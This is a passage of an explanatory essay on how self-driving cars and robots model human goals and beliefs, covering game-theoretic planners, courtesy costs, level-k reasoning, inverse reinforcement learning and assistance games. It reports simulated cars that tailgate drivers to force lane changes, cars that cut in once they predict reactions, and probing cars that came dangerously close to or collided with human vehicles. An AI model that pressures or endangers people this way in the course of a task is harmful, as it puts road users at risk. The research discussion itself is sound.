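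Their alternative uses two planners. The strategic planner looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a simplified model of how cars move. At each step, the simulated driver responds to the car's current action, so she doesn't have to guess its plan. The planner works backwards from the end of the five seconds to compute how good each position is for the car, given how the car and the driver react to each other. The tactical planner then works out the car's exact path for the next half-second, using realistic steering and acceleration and taking into account the strategic value of the position where the path ends. In a simulated overtaking task, a car with only the tactical planner sped up, braked and stayed behind the driver, while a car with both planners changed lanes, passed her and moved back into the lane.

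The strategic planner also allows for human mistakes. It assumes noisy rationality, which means that people usually but not always pick the better option, and the rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably they do so. In the merge described earlier, suppose yielding is worth 4 points more to the driver than holding her speed. Her probability of yielding is then 1/(1 + e^(−4β)). With β at 1, that is about 0.98, and the robot merges. With β at 0.3, it is about 0.77, merging carries a penalty of 23, and the robot waits. Fisac and colleagues saw the same switch in their overtaking task, where the car passed with β at 1 and stayed behind with β below 0.3. So a car can model people as agents and still be cautious if it has an accurate measure of how far to trust the model.

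The researchers' evidence is limited because they simulated the human drivers too and studied only one at a time. Computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, so they could not easily include more. One of the winning strategies is also rather unpleasant. The version of the car that allowed for the driver changing lanes began by tailgating her to give her a reason to move over.

### Selfish cars and courteous cars

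The tailgating supports an observation in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) that cars with selfish objectives do little harm if they merely keep out of people's way. Once such cars can predict how people will react, they start to cut in and inch forward at junctions. The better a car predicts people, the more important it is that its objective includes everything its designers care about. This is awkward for the larger argument, because fixing the fault in the second premise can make a car's behaviour worse for the people around it.

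Sun and colleagues therefore add a courtesy term to the car's costs. It measures how much worse off the other driver is because of the car:

courtesy cost = max(0, driver's cost given the car's plan − driver's cost in the alternative).

The robot minimises its own cost plus λ times this amount, where λ is the weight given to courtesy. In the running example, merging cost the robot 2 and waiting cost it 3. The driver yields 98% of the time, so if yielding costs her 2 and λ is 1, the cost of merging rises to 2 + 0.98 × 2 = 3.96. That is more than the cost of waiting, so the robot waits, even though its forecast of what she will do has not changed.

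Whether a car is discourteous depends on what its behaviour is compared with. Sun and colleagues consider three alternatives: the car is absent, it does everything it can to help the other driver, or it carries on as it was. They apply these to a driver who wants to turn right into the path of the car, which is coming from her left. Compared with carrying on, the car can go first without discourtesy, because she would have had to wait anyway. By either of the other standards, it should slow down and let her out. Choosing among the standards is a judgement about what road users owe one another, which data about her driving cannot settle.

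Human drivers also seem to show something like courtesy. Sun and colleagues took 153 lane changes recorded on a Californian motorway, fitted reward functions to 100 of them and used these to predict the other 53. Including a courtesy term brought the predictions significantly closer to the paths people took. But they warn against copying the human value of λ into cars, because people may not want a car to optimise a model of how humans drive.

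Schwarting and colleagues treat consideration for others as something that varies from driver to driver. They borrow a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which is an angle, φ, describing how a person weighs their own reward against someone else's:

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward.

An egoist has an angle of 0° and ignores the other person. A prosocial person, at 45°, weighs both people equally. An altruist, at 90°, cares only about the other person, and a competitive person, at −45°, wants to do better than the other person. Suppose a driver can brake to let an oncoming car turn left, and that by braking she would lose 1 and the other driver would gain 3. An egoist scores braking at −1 and keeps going. A prosocial driver scores it at 0.71 × (−1 + 3), or about 1.4, and brakes. The decision changes from keeping going to braking at an angle of about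 18°.

A car can estimate a driver's angle by predicting the path that each candidate angle would produce and checking which path best fits what the driver is doing. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 recorded motorway merges, setting the prediction error of a model without interaction at 1. The error was 0.947 for a game among pure egoists, 0.821 with the best fixed angles, and 0.753 with angles updated during the merge. Most of the improvement therefore came from what the model assumed people care about, and little came from treating them as players in a game. The estimated angle may also reflect circumstances unrelated to character, such as a driver running out of slip road. Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers looked more competitive than the rest, but the demands of merging could explain this.

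More recent planners still use games, but with fewer players. In *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025) draw a graph of who is interacting with whom and have the car choose a limited number of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians to treat as players. This takes far less computation than including everyone. It also leads to less needless yielding than the more common approach of playing a separate game with each neighbour, presumably because a car need not give way to a driver who is already waiting for a cyclist. The method keeps the idea that road users react to one another. As in 2018, the evidence for the method comes from simulation, in this case of junctions.

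### Two collisions

In the collision described earlier, in Mountain View in February 2016, a Google car was moving back towards the middle of its lane at 2 mph when it collided with a bus. Google reported that the car had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield, because the car was ahead of it. This account suggests that the car did not treat the bus simply as an obstacle, although Slate's diagnosis, a lack of social fluency, implies that it did. A car with a fixed forecast would have projected the bus forward at its current speed and stayed where it was. This car moved because it overestimated how likely the driver was to make room. Google has not published enough to show whether the software reasoned about the driver's goals or just applied a statistic about who yields to whom. Its remedy was statistical, since it adjusted the software to treat buses and other large vehicles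 as less likely to yield.

The death of Elaine Herzberg is harder to classify. On the night of 18 March 2018 she was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car struck and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier movement to predict her path. It also assigned goals by label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane, but it gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then held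 off braking for one second because Uber had built in a delay to avoid reacting to false alarms.

Perception failed because the software could not classify her consistently. Its model of people also failed, since even with the right label it would not have predicted that she would cross. But the failure did not involve influence, because the software did not need to predict how she would react to the car, or even identify her as a person. She was walking steadily, so extrapolating from her last few positions, as one would for a rolling ball, would probably have placed her in the car's path and worked better than the software's crude attribution of goals. The Board, however, found that the probable cause was the safety operator's inattention while looking at her phone, and that Uber's poor safety management contributed.

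The Google car acted on a predicted reaction that did not happen, and the Uber car assigned goals by category and got them wrong. Neither collision can be explained simply by a car mistaking people for things. Both support the narrower claim that a car modeling people needs to detect when its model is unreliable and fall back on keeping its distance.

### Dogs, toddlers and empty cars

Dragan's contrast is between people and things, but some road users fit neither category. A dog chasing a ball has a goal and reacts to cars, so it counts as an agent. But it doesn't understand right of way, or that a car edging forward is claiming the space. A model trained on dogs' behavior to predict how the dog will respond to the car's actions would help, but a best-response model with a human driver's reward function would do more harm than good.

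For planning purposes, a toddler at the kerb is more like a dog than an adult pedestrian. She may want something across the road and have no idea how fast the car is coming, and she is too young to reason about what the driver believes or intends. The car must therefore do all the modelling, and it should neither negotiate with her nor expect her to protect herself.

While a driver is asleep, a fixed forecast is the right one, because she is not steering towards her goals and her car will carry on much as it is whatever the robot does. The robot's problem is to find out that she is asleep. Sadigh studied a milder version of this problem, with distracted drivers. The robot car keeps a running probability that the driver is attentive, and part of its reward comes from reducing its uncertainty. If the probability starts at 50% and nudging towards her lane would move it to 90%, the uncertainty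 would fall from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the nudge may be worth making. In a simulator study, eight people drove either attentively or while playing a game on a phone, and the car identified their state more accurately when it probed them than when it only watched. However, probing is risky when the driver is not looking. Sadigh reports that in some cases the cars came dangerously close to the human's vehicle and even collided with it, because their reward function did not balance safety and progress well enough.

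The best-response model may describe an empty driverless car better than it describes any human, because the car may literally be maximising a reward function. An "agent" in the planner's sense therefore need not have a mind, or even carry a person who has one. Nested planning could also fail when two such cars meet. If each plans on the assumption that the other will treat its plan as fixed and adapt to it, both may go at once.

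### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

If cars predict people well and always give way to them, people may take advantage. The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball made this argument in a 2018 paper, which Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes. Crossing the road is a game of chicken, and pedestrians often wait because a human driver might be distracted or refuse to yield. They have less reason to wait if they can trust the car to stop. Suppose a pedestrian rates the harm of waiting at 3 and the harm of being hit at 10,000. If one driver in a thousand would fail to stop, the expected harm of stepping out is 10, so she waits. With self-driving cars, if only one in a hundred thousand would fail to stop, the expected harm falls to 0.1 and she crosses.

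Millard-Ball describes three possible futures. In one, pedestrians take over city centres and cars drop their passengers at the edge. In another, governments protect traffic with fences and fines, and place most of the liability on people who cross unlawfully. In the third, many people keep driving themselves, because a human driver still has the advantage in the game of chicken and arrives sooner.

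A theory of mind does not answer this objection, because the pedestrian is relying on what she knows about the car. A car that recognized her bluff would still have to stop if she stepped out. A better model of her can reduce unnecessary stops by distinguishing someone about to cross from someone waiting for a friend. Treating people as obstacles does not solve the problem either, because a car that gives way to any projected path is at least as easy to hold up. Slate's vision researcher imagined pranksters stopping such a car with an outstretched foot.

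Fear may also do less to keep people on the pavement than the argument implies. At the crossings in Leeds, Athens and Munich described earlier, few pedestrians can have thought that a driver who had seen them would deliberately hit them. They had other reasons to wait, including habit and consideration for others. Before stepping out, a pedestrian would also have to be sure that the approaching car was driverless and that its sensors had detected her, which is not a safe assumption after the Tempe crash. When pedestrians do exploit driverless cars, it is mainly the people inside who lose out. Pedestrians may be happy with Millard-Ball's first scenario, in which they can cross when they like, so whether a car that lets them do so is misaligned depends on whose preferences count.

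### Two senses of treating someone as an object

Complaints that cars treat people like objects are persuasive partly because they sound moral. In ethics, treating someone as an object means disregarding her interests or using her merely as a tool, which Kant held that nobody may do to another person. In Dragan's contrast, it means predicting her movements without accounting for her decisions. A car can do the second without doing the first at all. If it projects everyone's path in a straight line and gives them all a wide berth, it wrongs nobody, even though it doesn't model anyone's goals. A sleeping driver makes no decisions, so her motion can be predicted like a rolling ball's, but she is owed the same care as when she is awake.

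A car can also model someone as an agent in order to use her. Sadigh describes the human driver as part of an "underactuated system", an engineering term for a machine with some parts that its controller can move only indirectly. The car controls its own steering directly and the driver's through her reactions. This is not necessarily sinister, since people influence one another in traffic all the time and deliberate influence is only sometimes manipulation. A car that backs up at a junction gives the other driver room that she can see and use, while a car that tailgates her gets her to move by making it unpleasant to stay. A best-response model represents both in the same way, as a change in u_R that produces a useful change in u_H, so any preference between them has to come from the car's reward function.

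## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

The planners described so far start from a typical driver's reward function and predict what she will do. But a car also encounters particular people whose goals it does not know, and who may not have seen what it has seen. It can observe only their behaviour, so it has to infer the goals and beliefs that would explain their actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) named this approach inverse planning because it runs a model of human planning in reverse. When the model covers beliefs as well as goals, researchers call it Bayesian theory of mind.

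### Running the model backwards

The forward model is usually noisy rationality. Let Q_g(a) be the value of action a to a person with goal g, including what she can expect to gain afterwards. The probability that she chooses a is then

P(a | g) = exp(β × Q_g(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q_g(a′)),

where the sum covers every action a′ open to her. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she picks the best action. With only two actions, the formula reduces to the one used earlier for a driver deciding whether to yield to a merging car.

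Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) × P(g).

Here P(g) is the probability of the goal before the machine sees the action, and ∝ means that the machine rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

For example, a person at the kerb either wants to cross or is waiting for a friend, and the car initially assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. To someone who wants to cross, stepping forward is worth 2 and standing still 0. To someone who is waiting, stepping forward is worth 0 and standing still 1. With β at 1, the first would step forward with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and the second with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. If the person steps forward, the probability that she wants to cross rises to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or 0.77.

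Other values of β lead to different conclusions from the same step:

| β | She wants to cross, after one step | She will step forward again | She wants to cross, if she stands still instead of stepping again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The car's conclusion about her goal therefore depends on how rational it assumes she is. With β at 0.2, it learns almost nothing from her behaviour. With β at 3, it is 95% sure that she wants to cross, and if she then hesitates, it becomes 95% sure that she doesn't. If it assumed perfect rationality, it would assign zero probability to her waiting after a single step, and no later evidence could raise that probability, because Bayes' rule would multiply every new likelihood by zero.

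The car also cannot measure β just by watching her. In the formula, β appears only multiplied by the values, so a person who values stepping at 2 and has a β of 1 behaves exactly like one who values it at 4 and has a β of 0.5. An engineer has to fix the scale of the values before estimating β.

### Adding beliefs

The kerb example assumes that the person knows what is on the road. Without that assumption, the values have to depend on what the person believes. In the earlier van example, a woman behind a parked van wants to cross as a car approaches. Suppose stepping out is worth 2 to her if she believes the road is empty and −4 if she believes a car is coming, and standing still is worth 0. With β at 1, she steps out with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

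The car can infer what she probably believes from what she can see. If the van makes it 90% likely that she believes the road is empty, she will step out with probability 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.79. A model that assumes people hold only true beliefs would give a probability of 0.02.

The car can also infer her belief from what she does. Suppose there is no van and she has a clear view, so the chance that she has missed the car is only 10%. Then she steps off the kerb. The probability that she has missed it rises to

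(0.1 × 0.88) / (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 0.84,

and the probability that she will keep walking is about 0.75. A model restricted to true beliefs has to treat the step as a random slip, and it still gives her a 98% chance of stopping. With suitable hypotheses, the same method could handle the pedestrian who misreads an indicator, which the best-response model could not represent.

The inference depends on which explanations the engineer has included. If the model includes pedestrians so late for a bus that they would step out in front of a car they had seen, stepping out is weaker evidence that a pedestrian hasn't seen the car. The example of Ben and the anchovies has the same problem, because a single action fits several pairs of belief and desire. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) therefore makes the probability of an action depend on goal and belief together,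 and infers both at once.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give a fuller version, in which the probability of an explanation is proportional to the product of four terms:

The joint probability of the scene and a person's desires, first beliefs, observations, new beliefs and actions is P(desires, first beliefs, scene) × P(what she sees | scene) × P(new beliefs | what she sees, first beliefs) × P(actions | new beliefs, desires).

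The second term comes from geometry, on the assumption that she notices everything in her line of sight. This assumption would be risky if she were looking at her phone.

### Comparing the model with people's judgements

The 2009 experiments tested whether people infer goals in this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot, described in the instructions as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. The animation paused partway and participants rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went round a solid wall, they rated A and B about equally likely, because the dot was on the shortest route to both. When it took the same route round a wall with a gap in it, they rated B lower, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

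A model in which the alien occasionally changed its goal matched the average ratings with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. However, a heuristic that used only the alien's last move scored 0.96. It failed mainly in a few cases where the last move was ambiguous but the earlier route was informative. The gap was slightly wider when another group judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point, with the model scoring 0.95 and the heuristic 0.91.

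The third experiment gave clearer evidence against the heuristic, but also evidence against the model with changing goals. Its 23 participants watched an alien make several journeys and predicted its route from a new starting point. If the alien's paths kept passing through the same out-of-the-way spot, participants inferred that it meant to stop there. A third model, which allowed for such stops, had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.54 for extended versions of the other two.

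The value of β that best fitted people's judgements also changed, from 2 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants in the second experiment assumed the aliens were more erratic, partly because the instructions said that scientists were unsure how the aliens chose where to go. In the third, the aliens' paths were less erratic. People seem to adjust how rational they assume others to be, which a car with a fixed β cannot do.

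The 2017 experiments tested how people infer beliefs as well as goals. In one scenario, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had believed that a Mexican truck was probably behind the building, although none appeared in the scene. Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only a student's path and had to infer which food cart stood where.

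Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of unseen carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

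The second row shows that a model without false beliefs cannot predict the beliefs people attribute to others, and also does worse on desires. The last row partly supports the sceptics discussed earlier, who explain apparent mind-reading by learned cues, because motion cues predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model. But the cues needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second, where they still did much worse. The full model needed little more than a new value of β for the second experiment. Premack and Woodruff had similar doubts about explaining Sarah's choices by habit.

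All these correlations measure agreement with observers. They cannot show whether the observers were right, because the dots and students had no actual goals or beliefs. Baker and colleagues also left out five of their original 78 scenarios because the student's behaviour in them did not fit any rational explanation. They acknowledge that people may expect others to be more rational than they are. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people interpret one another as roughly rational, but much weaker evidence of what people will do, which a car needs to predict.

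### "I think that you think"

In the mazes and food-truck scenes, the observer could not affect the person being observed. On a road, the pedestrian is also trying to predict the driver, which leads to the endless regress described earlier. Level-k reasoning ends this regress by limiting each person's depth of reasoning. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) defines a level-0 player as strategically unsophisticated. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players, and so on.

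Models of driving often assume that a level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary obstacles, which is the mistake Dragan accuses driverless cars of making. Here is how the levels might work when one driver has to merge in front of another:

| Level | Merging driver | Driver already in the lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes, because the space is empty now | Holds her speed, because nothing is in her way now |
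| 1 | Waits, expecting the other to hold her speed | Slows, expecting the other to go |
| 2 | Goes, expecting the other to slow | Holds her speed, expecting the other to wait |

The merge goes smoothly when one driver reasons exactly one level deeper than the other, because the deeper reasoner then correctly expects what the other will do. If both are level 1, both give way and nobody moves, and if both are level 2, neither gives way.

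According to *Designing Shared Information Displays for Agents of Varying Strategic Sophistication* (2023), earlier research suggests that people usually think one or two steps deep in strategic games. That is fewer than the roughly four steps that Premack and Woodruff thought people could comfortably handle, but a driver also has less time. It is also odd to assume that each player is certain everyone else is exactly one level below. *CHARMS* (2025), a driving model, relaxes this assumption by giving drivers at each level a belief about how common the other levels are.

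Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, tried to infer drivers' levels from real traffic. They used quantal level-k, a version in which drivers at level 1 and above choose by the noisy-rationality formula. The data came from recordings of forced merges, 30 for training and 15 for testing. Their method estimates how much each driver cares about progress, comfort and safety while inferring the driver's level by Bayes' rule. For example, suppose a level-1 driver would accelerate with probability 0.2 and a level-2 driver with probability 0.7. If a driver accelerates, the probability that she is level 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.78. If she does the same half a second later, it rises to 0.92.

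Tian and colleagues then had each model regenerate the 15 test merges and compared the results with what the drivers had done.

| Model | Correct decisions about yielding | Average distance from the real path (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Infers each driver's level | 0.93 | 10.86 |
| Assumes everyone reasons one step deep | 0.73 | 17.38 |
| Assigns one driver to lead and the other to follow | 0.60 | 24.02 |

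The simpler models failed in different ways. In one test merge, the model that assumed everyone reasons one step deep produced the level-1 deadlock, with both drivers trying to yield until the merging driver ran out of road. The leader-follower model assumed that each driver knew the other's path in advance, so each tried to accommodate the other and the wrong one gave way. Sadigh and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, whose planners were discussed in the previous section, had learned drivers' reward functions with this kind of model. A wrong assumption about who follows whom can distort the estimate of what drivers care about. For the driver already in the lane, the leader-follower model's estimate varied with the starting point of the calculation, sometimes emphasising safety and sometimes progress.

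The gain is large, but it comes from a small test. If each merge counts once, the three models were right in 14, 11 and 9 of 15 cases. A better fit also doesn't show that drivers reason at the levels the model assigns them. Gill and Rosokha studied 394 students playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that choices alone could not clearly distinguish the levels from one another, or level-k reasoning from confusion or imitation. They had to ask the players what they expected others to do. The merging table has the same problem, since a driver who holds her speed may be level 0 or level 2. A whole path contains more evidence than a single choice, but nobody asked these drivers what they believed.

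A car can also use the method while driving. In *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, Dai, Bae and Isele (2023) had a simulated car infer both the level and the rationality coefficient of nearby drivers as it changed lanes. Its beliefs were accurate 79–81% of the time, and 82–88% when it earned a bonus for actions that would reveal more about those drivers. To limit computation, it reasoned about at most two drivers and treated the others as obstacles moving at constant speed.

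### Why engineers use an implausible model

Pedestrians do not calculate the exponentials in the 2017 model's formula. The model also requires finding the best plan under uncertainty, which is intractable in general, and road users have only a second or two. Baker and colleagues reply that their model describes the conclusions people reach and makes no claim about the steps they take. This is a fair defence of a theory about how observers judge others, but a car relies on the same formula to describe how people act, and the formula has other faults when used that way.

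The formula for approximate rationality predicts that the most harmful mistakes are the rarest. If stepping in front of a car she knows about is worth −10 to a pedestrian instead of −4, the predicted probability that she does it falls from 2% to about one in 22,000. But people misjudge speeds or fail to look even when the mistake could kill them. *Generic Prediction Architecture Considering both Rational and Irrational Driving Behaviors* (Hu, Sun and Tomizuka, 2019) points out that drivers misjudge what others will do, overlook them and take risks for their own benefit, while novices may brake when they shouldn't. A model that assumes approximate rationality can therefore miss real dangers. Adding beliefs to the model helps it account for oversights, but not for errors that are consistently biased in one direction.

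The predictions also depend on how the engineer lists the options. In the kerb example, someone who wants to cross steps forward with probability 0.88. If the engineer lists stepping with the left foot and with the right foot as separate actions, each worth 2, the probability rises to 0.94, although nothing about the person has changed.

The level-k model used by Tian and colleagues also assumes that each driver believes everyone else is as rational as she is, and that her level stays fixed throughout the encounter. Tian and colleagues noticed that real drivers sometimes seemed to compete for the higher level in the first moments of a merge. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists computational demands and the difficulty of specifying what drivers want among the weaknesses of game-theoretic models in general.

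Engineers accept these faults mainly because the model can predict behaviour in situations it has never encountered. A person who wants to cross will probably take a sensible route even at an unfamiliar junction, and a planner can work out that route. Hu and colleagues contrast this with learned predictors, which can easily fail in situations missing from their training data and may amplify any bias in that data. Assuming rationality also reduces the data needed, which is how Tian and colleagues could learn from only 30 merges.

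The two approaches can be combined. Hu and colleagues generate some predictions from recorded driving and others by assuming that the driver is rational, then use Bayes' rule to give more weight to whichever set has recently matched the driver's behaviour better. Other researchers keep the backward inference but replace the rational planner. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot builds a structure with a person whose target design it cannot see. A language model suggests what the person would plausibly do for each possible target, and the robot favours the targets whose suggestions fit what the person has done. This avoids computing the best plan for every target, but the accuracy of the robot's inferences then depends on how well the language model predicts people's behaviour.

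## Learning what people want by working with them

A robot could work out what its owner wants done by the same backward reasoning a car uses to infer whether a pedestrian wants to cross. The argument's third premise is that the robot will have to reason this way because people cannot write down in full what they want. The standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

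The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell call degeneracy, is that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. Someone who walks round a lawn instead of across it may dislike wet grass, respect the gardener or enjoy the longer walk. A reward function that gives every outcome zero also fits, since every route is then equally good. Ng and Russell propose choosing the function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the all-zero function, but the function with the widest margin may not match what the person really wants. If she may also be irrational, even more reward functions could explain her behaviour.

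A robot that learned the right reward function could still be a poor helper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning. If it adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize her reward, whatever that turns out to be. A harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes she is making coffee as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were learning from her. Someone who wanted a robot to take over the job might stop to show it where the spare beans are, explain what happens if the pot stays on the heat, or answer its question about what a button does.

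### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore proposed the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It has these parts:

- A person and a robot act in the same world, and each sees what the other does.
- Both receive the same reward, which depends on their actions and on a parameter, θ, that stands for what the person wants.
- The person knows θ. The robot has only a probability for each value it might take, and the person knows those probabilities too.
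- A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that makes their expected total reward as large as possible.

The robot can earn more of the reward it shares with the person once it knows θ. This gives the robot a reason to learn θ and the person a reason to reveal it, so nobody has to program the robot to be curious or instruct the person to help.

One example is a workshop that makes paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ points and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If it knows nothing about θ, its best choice is 50 of each, which earns 50 points. If it could ask for θ before choosing, it would earn about 68 on average, so a truthful answer is worth about 18 points.

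Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes that she will simply make what she likes best. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 to her. The robot concludes that she prefers staples, probably by a good deal, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, they are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but ends up about 4 better off overall. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, although an expert working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. So even when the robot expects her to act efficiently, she can sometimes teach it better by acting less efficiently.

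Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A simulated expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that place was. A simulated teacher also visited the other rewarding places, and the robot did significantly better after learning from it. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed the teacher was rational, but not perfectly so. A robot that assumes perfect rationality cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that produce the same optimal path.

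### Teaching, and expecting to be taught

In the workshop, the person adapts to the robot, but the robot does not adapt to being taught. Fisac and colleagues wanted each to adapt to the other. They call a person pedagogic if she chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and a robot pragmatic if it assumes she is doing so when it interprets her actions. The terms come from research on language and teaching. For example, a listener who hears "some of the guests have left" concludes that others are still there, because a helpful speaker would otherwise have said "all".

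In their model, the person chooses by the noisy-rationality formula, but the value of an action includes its effect on the robot's beliefs. This makes the problem circular, because the value of an action to her depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how likely she is to choose that action for each thing she might want. Fisac and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which her choices are sensible given the robot's interpretation and the interpretation is correct given her choices. They solve for it at the last step of the task and work backwards, so neither player has to follow an endless chain of "she thinks that I think".

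They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen. A person wants either soup or salad and does not say which. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Soup also needs the tomatoes puréed, and salad also needs spinach. The person and the robot can both chop, but only the robot can purée or toast. The person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing she wants salad.

On the second turn, she waits. A literal robot, one that uses standard inverse reinforcement learning, assumes she acts as if it already knew what she wanted. Under that assumption, she might wait even if she wanted salad, leaving the robot to add the spinach, so it learns little from her waiting. A pragmatic robot reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added spinach to clear up any doubt. She didn't, so it infers that she probably wants soup.

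Suppose, using invented numbers, that each robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that she wants soup. If the literal robot assumes she waits 60% of the time when she wants soup and 50% when she wants salad, her waiting raises that probability only to 0.23. If the pragmatic robot assumes 90% and 10%, the same wait raises it to 0.69, so only the pragmatic robot makes soup.

Fisac and colleagues then computed how often the pair would cook the right dish when there were four recipes and the robot began with no idea which one the person wanted.

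| How rational the person is | Standard inverse reinforcement learning | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching more than doubles the success rate at β = 5 but hardly helps at β = 1, where both pairs do about as well as a cook who picks one of the four recipes at random. A person who acts that erratically cannot send a clear signal, however well the robot understands teaching.

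These figures come from simulated people who behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted. They show what a robot could gain from expecting to be taught if its model is right, but they don't show that real cooks teach this way. Even two perfectly rational players may fail to settle on the same signals. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a red and a blue button and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. The person can press blue to get either object, as long as both players expect the same pairing. People tend to converge on the obvious pairing, much as drivers agree on what a flash of the headlights means, but the mathematics does not determine which pairing is obvious.

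### When people are not teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens if a robot expects to be taught but the person isn't teaching. Suppose a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees someone take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, a literal robot, which assumes the person is just going somewhere, puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, is certain that grass is forbidden, and that certainty is unfounded if the person was just going somewhere.

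The opposite mistake is to treat a teacher as someone who is just going somewhere, which leads the robot to learn too little. Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is never the worse of the two in any game where both players share a payoff. Suppose a literal person, who isn't teaching, is paired with a literal robot, which assumes she isn't. The literal robot is by definition her best partner, so replacing it with a pragmatic one cannot help. If she starts to teach instead, the pair does at least as well as before, because Milli and Dragan define teaching as a response that does at least as well as literal behaviour. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching.

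They also used recorded behaviour from 60 people who had crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours could be safe or lose the player points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own route. The others also earned whatever a learner would score after watching them, so they had a reason to teach. As the proof implies, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

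One reason is that not everyone who tries to teach does it the way the model predicts. The teaching model better described only 70.0% of the people who had a reason to teach, whereas the literal model better described 89.7% of those who had none. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have been more accurate than the literal one. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

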